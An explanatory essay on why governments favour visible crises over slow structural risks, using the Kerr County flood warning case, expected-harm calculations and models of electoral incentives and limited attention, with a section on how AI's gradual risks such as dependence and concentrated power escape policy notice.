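# Policy myopia: why governments favour visible crises over slow structural risks, and what changes when AI shapes the agenda

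## What policy myopia is and how to tell it from sensible priorities

Policy myopia is the tendency of governments to give visible, immediate problems more money or attention than a fair comparison of the harms would justify, at the expense of slow or hidden risks. For example, a county with a million dollars to spare might have to choose between repairing roads washed out by last month's storm and installing gauges and sirens along a river that may flood badly in the next few years. Residents complain about the roads every morning, but hardly anyone complains about a flood that has not happened. If the county repairs the roads even though the warning system would have prevented more harm, its choice is myopic.

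Kerr County, in the hills of central Texas, faced a similar choice for a decade. Local agencies tried several times to find roughly $1 million for a flood warning system on the Guadalupe River. That was about 1.5% of the county's annual budget, or two years of courthouse security, according to WABE's *A decade of missed opportunities*. The city of Kerrville declined to contribute $50,000. The state rejected one application because the county had no current hazard plan on file. It passed over another after Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, because counties in the Harvey disaster declaration came first. On July 4, 2025, the river rose before dawn and killed at least 108 people in the county, according to Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds* (2025). The Harvey grants paid for reducing future damage, so the choice was not simply between repair and prevention, but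 the last disaster determined where the prevention money went.

Definitions of policy myopia differ slightly. *Policy Myopia as a Source of Policy Failure*, a Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy brief on a paper by Sreeja Nair and Michael Howlett, describes it as putting immediate gains ahead of long-term sustainability. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes it as a preference for visible crises over invisible structural risks. The first definition concerns time and the second visibility. The two usually go together, but a chemical leaking into groundwater may be doing unseen harm today. Neither definition includes a standard for judging when the preference is a mistake. A fire brigade is not being short-sighted when it leaves a safety inspection to attend a burning house, though it also puts the visible crisis first.

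Salience is how strongly a problem stands out to the people deciding, whatever its real size. The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously considering at a given time. Prevention spending happens before a harm occurs, to avert it or limit the damage, while relief spending happens afterwards, to help those affected and to rebuild. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, count both sturdier infrastructure and warning systems as prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated that a dollar of preparedness saves about fifteen dollars of later damage, so the difference between prevention and relief matters for budgets.

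A structural risk is a danger that builds up as institutions, markets or technologies interact, with no single event or culprit behind it. The slow spread of housing across a flood plain is a rough example. Each house may be lawful and harmless on its own, but together they put a town in the water's path. A flash flood is hidden most of the time, but it is not a structural risk because it happens on a particular night.

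### A test with numbers

A government is myopic if it could reduce total expected harm, judged on information it already has, by moving one unit of money from a visible problem to a hidden one, but does not. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. The value of a preventive measure is the expected harm multiplied by the share of the damage the measure would avert. This value can then be compared with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

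A hypothetical county has $1 million, enough for either road repairs or a flood warning system. Repairing the roads would avert $1.5 million of harm from accidents, detours and further washouts. The warning system would last ten years, and the county's engineers put the chance of a severe flood in that time at 10%. Such a flood would do $60 million of harm, counting deaths and injuries at the value the county uses in its other decisions, and warnings would avert 40% of it. The warning system's expected benefit is 0.10 × $60 million × 0.40, or $2.4 million.

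| Use of $1 million | Chance of severe flood | Damage if it comes | Share averted | Expected harm averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road repairs | – | – | – | $1.5 million |
| Warning system | 10% | $60 million | 40% | $2.4 million |
| Warning system, rarer flood | 5% | $60 million | 40% | $1.2 million |

If the chance of a flood is 10%, a county that repairs its roads instead of protecting against the flood accepts $900,000 of extra expected harm, and it is myopic. If the chance is 5% and everything else stays the same, repairing the roads is the better choice by $300,000. The break-even probability is 6.25%. The county does the same thing in both cases, so its choice alone doesn't show whether it is myopic.

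The comparison is about how to spend the last dollar, not the whole budget. Repairing the only bridge to the hospital may be worth more than any siren, while resurfacing a quiet lane is worth less, so a sensible county does some of both. The amount compared also has to be large enough to buy something that works. After the flood in Kerr County, the Texas Legislature set aside $50 million for 30 counties, and the local river authority put up six sirens with $1 million of its reserves. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) reports that officials estimated the cost of a full system at $14 million or more. A year after the disaster, nine gauges measured the river's level across a county almost the size of the one that contains San Antonio. A former commissioner who led the project team told Satija and Grunau that installing sirens before working out the rest was not the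 best approach, but that the Legislature wanted it. Salience can affect what kind of prevention a government buys, as well as how much.

### Four things that resemble myopia

Discounting means counting a future harm for less than the same harm today, usually by a fixed percentage a year. Governments do this openly and often have good reasons. In the example, suppose the flood, if it comes, comes in year five, and road repairs bring their benefits at once. At a discount rate of 3%, the warning system's $2.4 million shrinks to about $2.1 million, which is still more than the figure for the roads. The two would be equal at a rate of nearly 10%. A county that applies 3% to its bridges and pensions but treats floods as though the rate were 10% cannot use discounting to justify choosing the roads.

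Plain ignorance is also different from myopia, because the test covers only what a government already knew. *Kerr County plan labeled flash flooding 'highly likely'* (Romero, Glasser and Simpson, 2025) reported that an emergency plan covering the county rated flash flooding "highly likely", with a "major" effect on public safety. In October 2024, city and county officials told the Federal Emergency Management Agency that a flood was likely within a year and named a warning system as one solution, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Before Tragedy, Texas Repeatedly Rejected Pleas for Flood Alarm Funding*. Neither warning predicted more than a hundred deaths in one night, but the neglect can't be blamed on not knowing that the river floods. Myopia sometimes causes ignorance, too. If a government refuses to pay for cheap monitoring, the test applies to the decision not to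 fund it.

Deliberate neglect for gain is different from myopia. Suppose a council keeps building rules loose on a flood plain because developers fund its members' campaigns. The members see the risk but gain from ignoring it. A rough test is whether the council would change course if the hidden harm became as vivid as the visible one. A myopic council would, but this one would probably keep the rules loose and find another justification. An official who favours relief because it wins votes also acts for gain, but this is still myopia, because the votes depend on what voters can see.

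A justified decision to wait is the hardest case to distinguish from myopia. Waiting makes sense when the money would prevent more harm elsewhere for now, or when delay is likely to bring better information or terms. In 2024 the state offered the Kerr river authority a $50,000 grant and a $950,000 interest-free loan for its warning system. The authority declined, unsure that it could repay the loan. Default could have brought state sanctions. The Texas Tribune (2025) and ProPublica found that at least 90 local governments had turned down money from the same fund, and leaders of about 30 of them said the grants covered too little of the cost. One of them, the small city of Kilgore, refused a grant that would have covered 13% of a $575,000 drainage study. Its pipes kept collapsing for years until it received a $300,000 federal grant, which its public works director attributed to luck.

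By this standard, the refusals in Kerr County should be judged differently. Axios found that the state's emergency managers had 565 applications for $4.5 billion and about $1 billion to give, so any rule would have disappointed most applicants. It is fair to criticise the rule they used, which ranked counties by the last disaster when the purpose was to prepare for the next. The river authority's worry about debt was defensible. Kerrville's refusal of $50,000 is much harder to defend, although some residents objected to sirens for their noise as well as their cost, and repeated false alarms are a real drawback that should be taken into account.

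### Why the test is hard to apply

When prevention works, people do not see the disaster it prevented. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a warning, the less credit the person who gave it receives afterwards. He describes a critic of his work who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never happened. It did not happen partly because governments signed the Montreal Protocol and cut the chemicals responsible.

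The Guadalupe flooded again in July 2026, with the new sirens in place. Kerr County sent four phone alerts, which it had failed to do the year before, and at least two people died across the flooded region, according to ABC News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026). Residents in some hard-hit places thought the preparation had helped, and it probably did, but we can only guess how many people would have died without it. Individual accounts are mixed. Mallonee (2026), in *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*, described a man who checked the river authority's new website at midnight, felt reassured and went to bed. Four hours later a neighbour's phone call woke him, after the water upstream had risen 25 feet. Of all the inputs in the table, officials may know least about the "share averted" column.

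Probabilities cause as much trouble. Two competent engineers could put the invented county's flood risk at 5% and 10%, and so disagree about whether the county was myopic even if they agreed on everything else. A practical solution is to calculate the break-even probability first, then check whether reasonable estimates fall on both sides of it. If every engineer's estimate is above the break-even figure of 6.25%, their disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. This works tolerably for rivers, which have a record of past floods, but badly for harms that have never occurred.

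### Why advanced AI is a hard case

AI systems produce visible incidents and slow risks at the same time, often through the same products. The visible incidents include fraud with cloned voices, faked intimate images and services that fail without warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes such criminal uses as well documented, though systematic data on their frequency remain thin. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, failures of capability or robustness make up about 20% of incidents, cyberattacks and weapons-related uses 18%, fraud and targeted manipulation 12%, and false or misleading information 11%. These figures give an idea of what reaches the public through the news, but they don't measure how much harm each type of incident causes.

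The slow risks are dependence, as people and offices lose the skill to work without AI; concentrated power, as a few firms come to supply what everyone needs; and loss of oversight, as officials keep approving decisions they can no longer check. Evidence on dependence is early, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions initial findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

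Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave an early account of why structural risks escape notice. Analysts had sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person does something bad with a system, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. This division draws attention to the last step before the harm. With a structural risk, changing any one actor's behaviour may do little to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

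In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety work underrates harms that build up through repeated use, because evidence of them is hard to gather. They call this "trajectory neglect". A user's fading confidence in their own judgment leaves no record that an investigator can copy and inspect, as a dangerous chatbot answer does. Causes are also hard to establish, since someone who grows isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of it or may have turned to it because they were already alone. And a researcher who wants to measure slow change must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. The position paper reasons from research on social media, so it makes the neglect plausible but does not measure it.

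This neglect might arise in ordinary practice, such as the auditing of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a list of risks for outside auditors to examine. The paper compares the list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents and finds that the list covers every serious case involving the most advanced general-purpose systems. It also states that structural risks are "not a design target" of the list, though it supports other work on them. That limit is reasonable for an audit of one company. But a comparison with past incidents could hardly have shown that structural risks were missing, because a slow shift in who holds power does not generate an incident report.

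Visible incidents sometimes lead investigators to a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigation showed that it had detected the victim in time to brake, and that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its rivals. Attention to a crash can therefore help prevention, provided somebody traces the crash back to its structural cause.

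The test is harder to apply to AI's slow risks because none of its inputs has an agreed value. Experts disagree about loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's power to direct it. According to a summary of the international report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some find the idea implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously. There is also little evidence from past experience for estimating what share of the harm a given safeguard would avert. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. So a government that spends its whole AI budget on fraud may be myopic, or it may be dealing sensibly with the harms it can measure. Anyone who calls it myopic should give at least a rough estimate of what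 the money would achieve elsewhere.

Scholars disagree about why governments favour visible crises over slow risks. Some argue that elections reward relief more than prevention, some that officials can attend to only a few problems at once, and others that putting visible problems first is often right. Sahoo expects AI systems that allocate money by salience to strengthen the bias until people lose control of their institutions, but this forecast rests on a simulation, not on any government's record. The opposing view is that AI could help officials notice slow risks in time to act.

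## The view that elections reward relief and not prevention

According to the electoral account of policy myopia, governments neglect prevention because it does not win votes. Officials want to keep their jobs, but voters reward relief after a disaster and overlook money spent before one, so an official who moves a dollar from relief to prevention loses votes and gains none. Even a county leader who knows exactly what a flood warning system is worth could therefore choose to repair the roads instead.

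Healy and Malhotra tested this account on American presidential elections, in the same study that estimated savings of fifteen dollars per dollar spent on preparedness. They combined data on election results, disaster damage and federal spending for about 3,100 counties across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending in their data was mostly direct payments, such as those to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. They chose presidential elections because the executive branch has a good deal of control over both kinds of spending.

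### What voters rewarded

Simply comparing counties could mislead, because a county on the Gulf Coast gets more hurricanes than one in the Midwest and may also vote differently for unrelated reasons. Healy and Malhotra therefore used county fixed effects, which compare each county only with itself at other elections, and year fixed effects, which remove the effect of anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. They also controlled for the damage a county had suffered and the previous vote share of the president's party there. They then tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received an unusually large amount of relief or preparedness money over the previous three years.

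The president's party did better after relief spending. The coefficient was 0.347, about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.11, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Spending is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the relief coefficient means that raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.6 percentage points for the party. The study's illustration, which also accounts for earlier preparedness spending, gives 0.77 points. The study estimates that about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote.

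With little data, a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. But the 95% interval for preparedness here is roughly −0.28 to 0.06, so even its upper end is far below the estimate for relief.

Federal spending fitted these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Counties also received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of their vote that the president's party had won at the last election. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern, as we would expect if it won no votes.

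The electoral account is less able to explain the trend. For every dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election and 1 cent in the three years before the 2004 election. (The later figure is 5 cents if firefighting grants count, though most of those were a response to terrorism.) A steady habit among voters could explain a steady gap, but not one that grew this much. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the agency's attention had also been drawn towards relief by critics who attacked the government for failing to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

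Relief spending does not always win votes, either. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the mishandled first days better than the generous payments that followed.

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Neglecting preparedness is a mistake only if preparedness works. Healy and Malhotra tested this by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this reduction was worth about $49.4 million, while 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar within a single election cycle.

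The estimate includes savings from later election cycles because a levee keeps protecting a town after the next election. Each cycle's savings are discounted for two reasons. Money could earn a return elsewhere, assumed to be 4% a year, or 17% over four years. Preparedness also wears out, at an assumed 6% a year, or 26% over four years. Each cycle's saving is therefore the previous one's divided by 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. The $7.37 counts as $5.00 in the first cycle, $3.39 in the second, $2.30 in the third and so on, for a total that approaches about $15.

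The 6% comes from a study of physical capital in manufacturing. A levee might last longer than factory equipment, but sirens, software and trained staff probably lose their value sooner. Changing only this number gives:

| Yearly depreciation | Value of $1 of preparedness |
| --- | --- |
| 6% (original estimate) | about $15 |
| 12% | about $9 |
| 20% | about $5 |

Preparedness still looks worth the money at a 20% depreciation rate. The statistical uncertainty matters about as much as the choice of rate. The estimate of 0.105 has a standard error of 0.042, and its 95% interval corresponds to benefits of about $3 to $27 per dollar spent at the original rate. The damage figures cover only property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit.

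A more serious problem is that $15 is an average over the projects the government funded. If officials fund the most urgent projects first, the best project they turned down would save less than the average. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge this. They also calculate that spending one more dollar per American on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle, $291 million in all, would have brought a net gain of about $4.07 billion. That figure is probably too high because it applies the average return to the extra spending. Testing for myopia requires knowing what the next dollar would return, which nobody has measured. But extra spending could return far less than the average and still be worthwhile, since a project one-fifth as good would return three dollars for each dollar spent.

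### Why relief might win more votes

Healy and Malhotra considered five explanations for the pattern and found some support for only one: relief goes to individuals, while preparedness is shared. A farmer keeps the whole of a payment for lost crops but gets only a small part of the benefit of a levee. To test this explanation, they split relief into direct payments and collective spending, such as clearing debris. Direct payments had a coefficient of 0.519, while the coefficient for collective relief was −0.051, effectively zero. This suggests that voters rewarded direct payments rather than relief in general. Voters might also reward preparedness if it came as a private benefit, such as a grant to raise a house above flood level, but the data are too limited to test this because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

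Another explanation is that voters do not see preparedness. Journalists cover rescues more readily than drainage works, and politicians like to appear beside the rescuers. If low visibility fully explained how people voted, big projects should have earned more votes than small ones, but they did not. However, size is only a rough measure of visibility, and Healy and Malhotra did not measure news coverage, which other researchers have linked to how vigorously governments respond to disasters.

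One programme offers limited evidence that visible prevention can win votes. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities either $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and community leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in the counties that took part than elsewhere. FEMA picked the communities, so something else about them may explain the difference. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. By some accounts, the programme had helped to limit the damage.

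Voters may also fail to reward prevention because its benefits come too late. A flood wall might first stop a flood ten years after the president who funded it has left office. If delay is the reason, spending on projects begun and finished within one presidential term should win more votes, since voters can at least tell which president was responsible. Such projects made up about 45% of preparedness spending, and their coefficient was −0.001.

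The fourth explanation is that nobody can see a disaster that prevention averted, a difficulty Tabarrok described in the case of the ozone layer. Healy and Malhotra did not test this explanation directly, but their regressions include a term for counties that received preparedness money in one cycle and suffered damage in the next, where the benefit should be easiest to notice. The coefficient on that term was close to zero. However, the presidency sometimes changed parties between the two cycles, so some voters may have had no reason to credit the incumbent party.

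Finally, Healy and Malhotra doubt that impatience explains much of why voters reward relief and not prevention, because spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over the last three years. Voters do forget how the economy performed. According to *What's the Half-Life of the Economic Vote?*, the effect of growth on votes halves after about a year and a half and nearly vanishes after five years. But forgetting the past is different from caring little about the future, and it should reduce the votes gained from relief paid early in a term as much as those gained from prevention.

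The evidence does not fully support Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters are myopic, meaning unwilling to spend on disasters that have not happened yet. Election returns show what voters reward, which may differ from what they want, and surveys by Gilens and colleagues found strong support for prevention.

### How sensible voters can produce the same result

Several theorists have built models in which governments underinvest in prevention even though voters fully understand their situation. If these models are right, the bias is harder to fix, because teaching voters about floods would not remove it.

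*Policy Myopia* (Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova, 2003) models voters who set a performance standard that an official must meet to stay in office. The official divides public investment between projects that pay off quickly and projects that pay off slowly, and voters cannot immediately see how much went into some of the projects. In the model, this delay produces a bias towards quick results only if elections give voters imperfect control over officials or the government cannot commit its tax revenue in advance. Voters then tolerate some short-termism because no standard available to them does better. *Policy myopia and economic growth* (Aidt and Dutta, 2007) presents a later version of the model. It traces the bias to a combination of delayed information, economic growth and limits on revenue, and argues that the bias eventually appears as government grows.

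Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013), in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, assume that an official wants to look competent. Voters cannot observe competence directly. They see only how well things are going, which also depends on luck and on how much the official has set aside for the future. Investing in the future makes the present look worse, and voters may mistake this for incompetence.

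Suppose a mayor invests *i* million dollars in flood defences, the town gains 2√*i* million dollars in the next term, and future gains count as much as present ones. The best investment is $1 million, which returns $2 million, because each extra dollar beyond that returns less than a dollar. The mayor cares about the town's welfare but also values a second term at $2.5 million. Ability and luck together make the town's results vary with a standard deviation of $1 million.

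Voters re-elect the mayor if the town does at least as well as they would expect under a mayor of average ability. Near that threshold, every $100,000 taken out of this year's results lowers the chance of re-election by about 4 percentage points. A second term is worth $2.5 million to the mayor, so a 4-point drop is an expected loss of $100,000. Each dollar invested therefore costs the mayor two dollars, one from the town's current results and one from the lower chance of re-election. The mayor stops investing when the last dollar returns only two dollars, which happens at $250,000, a quarter of the best amount.

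Voters in this town know that a mayor in this position will invest $250,000, and they set their threshold accordingly, so the mayor has a 50% chance of re-election. The chance would still be 50% if voters expected every mayor to invest the full million and every mayor did, so underinvesting gains the mayor no votes. But a mayor who alone invests the full million falls $750,000 short of what voters expect, and the chance drops to about 23%. The town would be $250,000 better off, while the mayor would give up prospects worth about $680,000.

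Now suppose the standard deviation of the town's fortunes doubles to $2 million. Voters can learn less from one bad year, so they punish it less, and the mayor raises the investment to about $440,000. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, uncertainty can therefore make politicians less short-sighted. It also gives them less reason to work hard, so voters may or may not be better off. Bonfiglioli and Gancia also found that, across 20 rich countries from 1975 to 2000, a rise of one percentage point in economic volatility preceded a fall in the deficit of about 0.35% of GDP. This is consistent with the model, although crises may push governments to cut deficits for other reasons.

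In the *Preventing Prevention* model (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), letting voters see the flood defences might not ease the mayor's problem, because voters do not know why an official is spending the money. An official who asks for a large levee budget may care about floods or may, for example, want to help a friend in construction. Voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more. Incumbents can foresee the punishment and avoid it, so it would seldom appear in election returns. The near-zero coefficient on preparedness is therefore consistent with the model but is not strong evidence for it.

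There is some evidence that distrust works this way outside the model. *Shortchanging the Future*, by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), argues that people who distrust their government have less reason to support policies that cost money now and bring benefits later, because they doubt the benefits will arrive. In a 2017 survey of 5,800 people in seven Latin American countries, respondents resisted higher taxes for education more than higher taxes for police or for help to the poor. Education takes the longest of the three to produce benefits. But people can also oppose education taxes for many reasons other than distrust.

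Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, challenge the related claim that voters are irrational if a hurricane changes how they vote. Officials don't cause hurricanes, but the damage depends partly on whether they maintained the drains and planned for emergencies. A storm therefore gives voters new information about their officials.

Suppose two-thirds of incumbents are competent, compared with half of challengers. Without a storm, voters learn nothing about their incumbent and sensibly re-elect every one. After a storm, they can see who prepared, and they keep only the competent two-thirds. A researcher would find that hurricanes cut the re-election rate from 100% to 67% and might conclude that voters blame politicians for the weather, even though the voters are choosing well. If voters had expected little of an incumbent, a disaster could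 instead help the incumbent by providing a chance to impress them.

Encouragingly, officials in this example who prepared keep their jobs when the storm comes, but such storms are rare. A flood with a 10% chance of happening in ten years has only about a 4% chance of happening in a four-year term, so an official who neglects the river has about a 96% chance of finishing the term without a flood. Even perfectly sensible voters therefore give officials only a weak incentive to prepare for rare events.

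Ashworth and colleagues point out that relief efforts may change what voters learn about an incumbent, so the response to relief cannot settle whether voters are rational. Some of that response may well be gratitude for competent work. But Healy and Malhotra found that only cheques won votes, although clearing debris quickly shows at least as much competence as sending a cheque. Self-interest seems the simpler explanation for that difference.

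### What happens when leaders expect to leave

If the wish for re-election causes myopia, leaders who cannot be re-elected should take a longer view. In the example above, a mayor who could not run again would invest the full million. But a departing leader might instead take a shorter view, borrowing and spending money and leaving the debt to a successor.

The cross-country evidence better supports the second possibility. Seiferling (2019), in *Fiscal deficits and executive planning horizons*, estimated each government's chance of losing power from past swings in votes and the size of its lead. In 79 countries between 1980 and 2012, governments certain to lose ran deficits that were larger by 0.64% to 1.05% of GDP than those of governments certain to stay. Governments seem to worry less about debt that their successors will have to repay.

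In another version of the calculation, which allows a curved relationship, deficits are largest when the government's chance of losing is about 48%. That would be consistent with governments spending heavily to win close races. However, the curve was statistically significant with only one of Seiferling's two measures of the chance of losing. In a smaller sample of 21 countries with more detailed electoral data, neither version of the calculation gave a significant result. Deficits are also an imperfect measure of myopia, since a government may borrow to build a levee that protects people for fifty years.

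The implication for term limits is discouraging but tentative. A term limit removes a leader's temptation to neglect the future in order to look good, but it also removes a reason to care what happens after leaving office. Bonfiglioli and Gancia think a one-term limit could help only when the private rewards of office are high and long-term policies matter more than leaders' hard work and the chance to keep good leaders. Seiferling measured the risk of losing power, which differs from a legal limit because a party can remain in office after its leader has to go.

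Direct studies of term limits have had conflicting results. Besley and Case, whose results Seiferling summarises, studied American governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that those who could not run again spent about $15 more per resident and raised taxes. *Term Limits* (Dalle Nogare and Ricciuti, 2008) compared leaders in 52 countries from 1977 to 2000 and found no significant difference in total spending, welfare spending or deficits between those who faced a limit and those who did not. None of these measures separates prevention from other spending, so neither study shows whether leaders who cannot run again build more flood defences.

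Longer terms may be a better idea, because they give a leader more time to show results without removing the reason to please voters. *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) examines 21 American states that moved their governors from two-year to four-year terms at different dates between 1937 and 2008. The change cut state spending and revenue by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP and had no clear effect on deficits. Most of the spending cut fell on day-to-day costs rather than investment. The effect came from governors who could run again, and was stronger where elections were close and where more households had owned a radio in 1930, a sign that voters could follow what their governor did.

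Cipullo and colleagues read the fall in current spending as consistent with governors giving priority to far-sighted investment. That is plausible, but spending less on running costs does not by itself put more money into prevention. A drawback of the longer terms was that budgets swung more over the electoral cycle, because governors spent about the same in election years as before and saved only in the other years.

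The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) scored congresses in Latin America and elsewhere on whether members build long careers, gain expertise and work through effective committees. A score about one standard deviation higher went with a ratio of investment to current spending about 12 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the ratio averages only about 22% in Latin America. Richer or better-run countries may have both stronger congresses and more investment, and the IDB's statistical controls cannot fully rule this out. If long careers do encourage investment, strict term limits for legislators would tend to discourage it.

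## The view that governments can attend to only a few problems at once

The attention account of policy myopia starts from the fact that officials have limited time, which would be true even if they never faced another election. Reading reports, holding hearings and drafting laws all take time, and the most noticeable problems use up nearly all of it. This can happen even when voters make no mistake. A county's residents and leaders could all value a flood warning system at what it is worth, and the project might still wait years for officials to take it up.

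### How problems win attention

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, argued that people in modern societies have plenty of information but too little attention to use it. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) think this describes politics well. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies hurry to supply information because their rivals will supply their own if they hold back, and Congress has created agencies to produce more. Legislators therefore rarely have to search for warnings and must decide which ones to ignore.

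In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people briefly feel confident that the government can solve the problem. Enthusiasm fades as they learn what a solution would cost, and attention moves on, often with the problem still unsolved. Downs saw some value in these bursts of attention, because the agencies and programmes they create often outlast them.

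In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some bursts of attention produce laws and others don't. He argued that change is likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. This opens a "policy window", which soon closes, so somebody needs to have the proposal ready in advance. When a window opened after the Kerr County flood, the sirens came before the rest of the plan.

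A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem onto the policy agenda. According to *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), the political scientist Thomas Birkland argued that such events matter because they are sudden, harmful and symbolically linked to a policy problem. A flash flood is a focusing event, and a serious accident involving AI might be one, but the gradual spread of houses across a flood plain is not.

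### A threshold for action

Jones and Baumgartner turned these ideas into a model. In each period, a government receives a signal of strength S, such as a year's worth of reports and complaints about one problem, and adds it to whatever it left unanswered in earlier periods. If the total is above a threshold C, the government responds in full, by βS, where β sets how much action a signal of a given strength produces. Otherwise it responds by only λβS, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. If λ is 0, the government does nothing until the total crosses the threshold, while if λ is 1, the threshold makes no difference.

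The threshold represents the effort of changing course, such as getting enough people to agree. The unanswered part of each signal carries over and strengthens the next one, so a full response also covers the backlog.

Suppose a county has a threshold of 60 points, with β at 1 and λ at 0.1. A storm that washes out the roads sends a signal of 70 points in one year, which is above the threshold, so the county responds in full straight away. Meanwhile, new houses on the flood plain send a signal of 10 points every year. In the first year the county responds with 1 point, perhaps a paragraph in a planning document, and leaves 9 unanswered. In the sixth year the new signal and the backlog add up to 55 points, still below the threshold. In the seventh year they reach 64, and the county acts.

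By then, the warnings about each problem total 70 points, and so do the county's responses to each. But the county dealt with the roads in the first year and did almost nothing about the houses during six years of building.

Jones and Baumgartner's model does not include forgetting. Without a full response, its backlog shrinks only when a signal points the other way, as a run of dry years might. But governments do forget, as staff leave, councils change and old reports go unread. Suppose the county forgets 20% of its backlog each year. If the backlog reached 45 points, the county would forget 9 points a year, as many as it adds. The total therefore never rises above 46 points, and the county never acts, although the building continues.

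| Signal | Year of full response | Size of full response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shock of 70 points | 1 | 70 |
| 10 points a year, nothing forgotten | 7 | 64 |
| 10 points a year, 10% of backlog forgotten each year | 11 | 63 |
| 10 points a year, 20% of backlog forgotten each year | Never | – |

The slow problem never reaches the threshold if the county forgets more than about 15% a year. The storm crosses the threshold in the year it happens, so forgetting doesn't affect it.

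Slow signals are not always serious, so the county's inaction could be harmless. If the inaction is myopic, the model can explain it without assuming that anyone misjudged the risk or gained from neglecting it.

### What budgets show

If governments work this way, most budgets should hardly change from year to year, and a few should change enormously. An older theory, incrementalism, treats each year's budget as last year's plus a modest adjustment. If each adjustment is the sum of many separate influences, the central limit theorem implies that the adjustments will follow a normal distribution, with plenty of moderate changes and almost no huge ones.

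Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme changes. It is calculated by raising each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, averaging the results and dividing by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 100 programmes' budgets all move by about 7%, half of them up and half down, the kurtosis is 1. If 98 budgets stay the same while one grows by 50% and one shrinks by 50%, the standard deviation is still about 7%, but the kurtosis is 50.

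Jones and Baumgartner plotted yearly inflation-adjusted changes in categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a normal distribution would produce. Other researchers have found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

The threshold model produces this shape too. Jones and Baumgartner simulated it over a million periods, with signals drawn from a normal distribution. With λ at 1, the responses had a kurtosis of 3, like the signals. Kurtosis rose as they raised the threshold and lowered λ. But real budgets had a taller central peak and fatter tails than the simulated ones, so the threshold alone can't fully explain them. Jones and Baumgartner attributed the gap to limits on people's attention and to the way reactions can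 reinforce each other, both of which they had left out of the model.

Limited attention could have this effect because people tend to fix on one indicator of a problem and neglect the rest. In another simulation, Jones and Baumgartner added five indicators, none of them normally distributed. With equal weights, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to the normal distribution's 3. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. Their example is Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared.

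Fat tails are weaker evidence for this account than they may seem, because the budget data pool very different kinds of programmes. If changes were normally distributed in every programme, with a standard deviation of 5% in half of them and 25% in the other half, the pooled data would have a kurtosis of about 5.6 even without any threshold.

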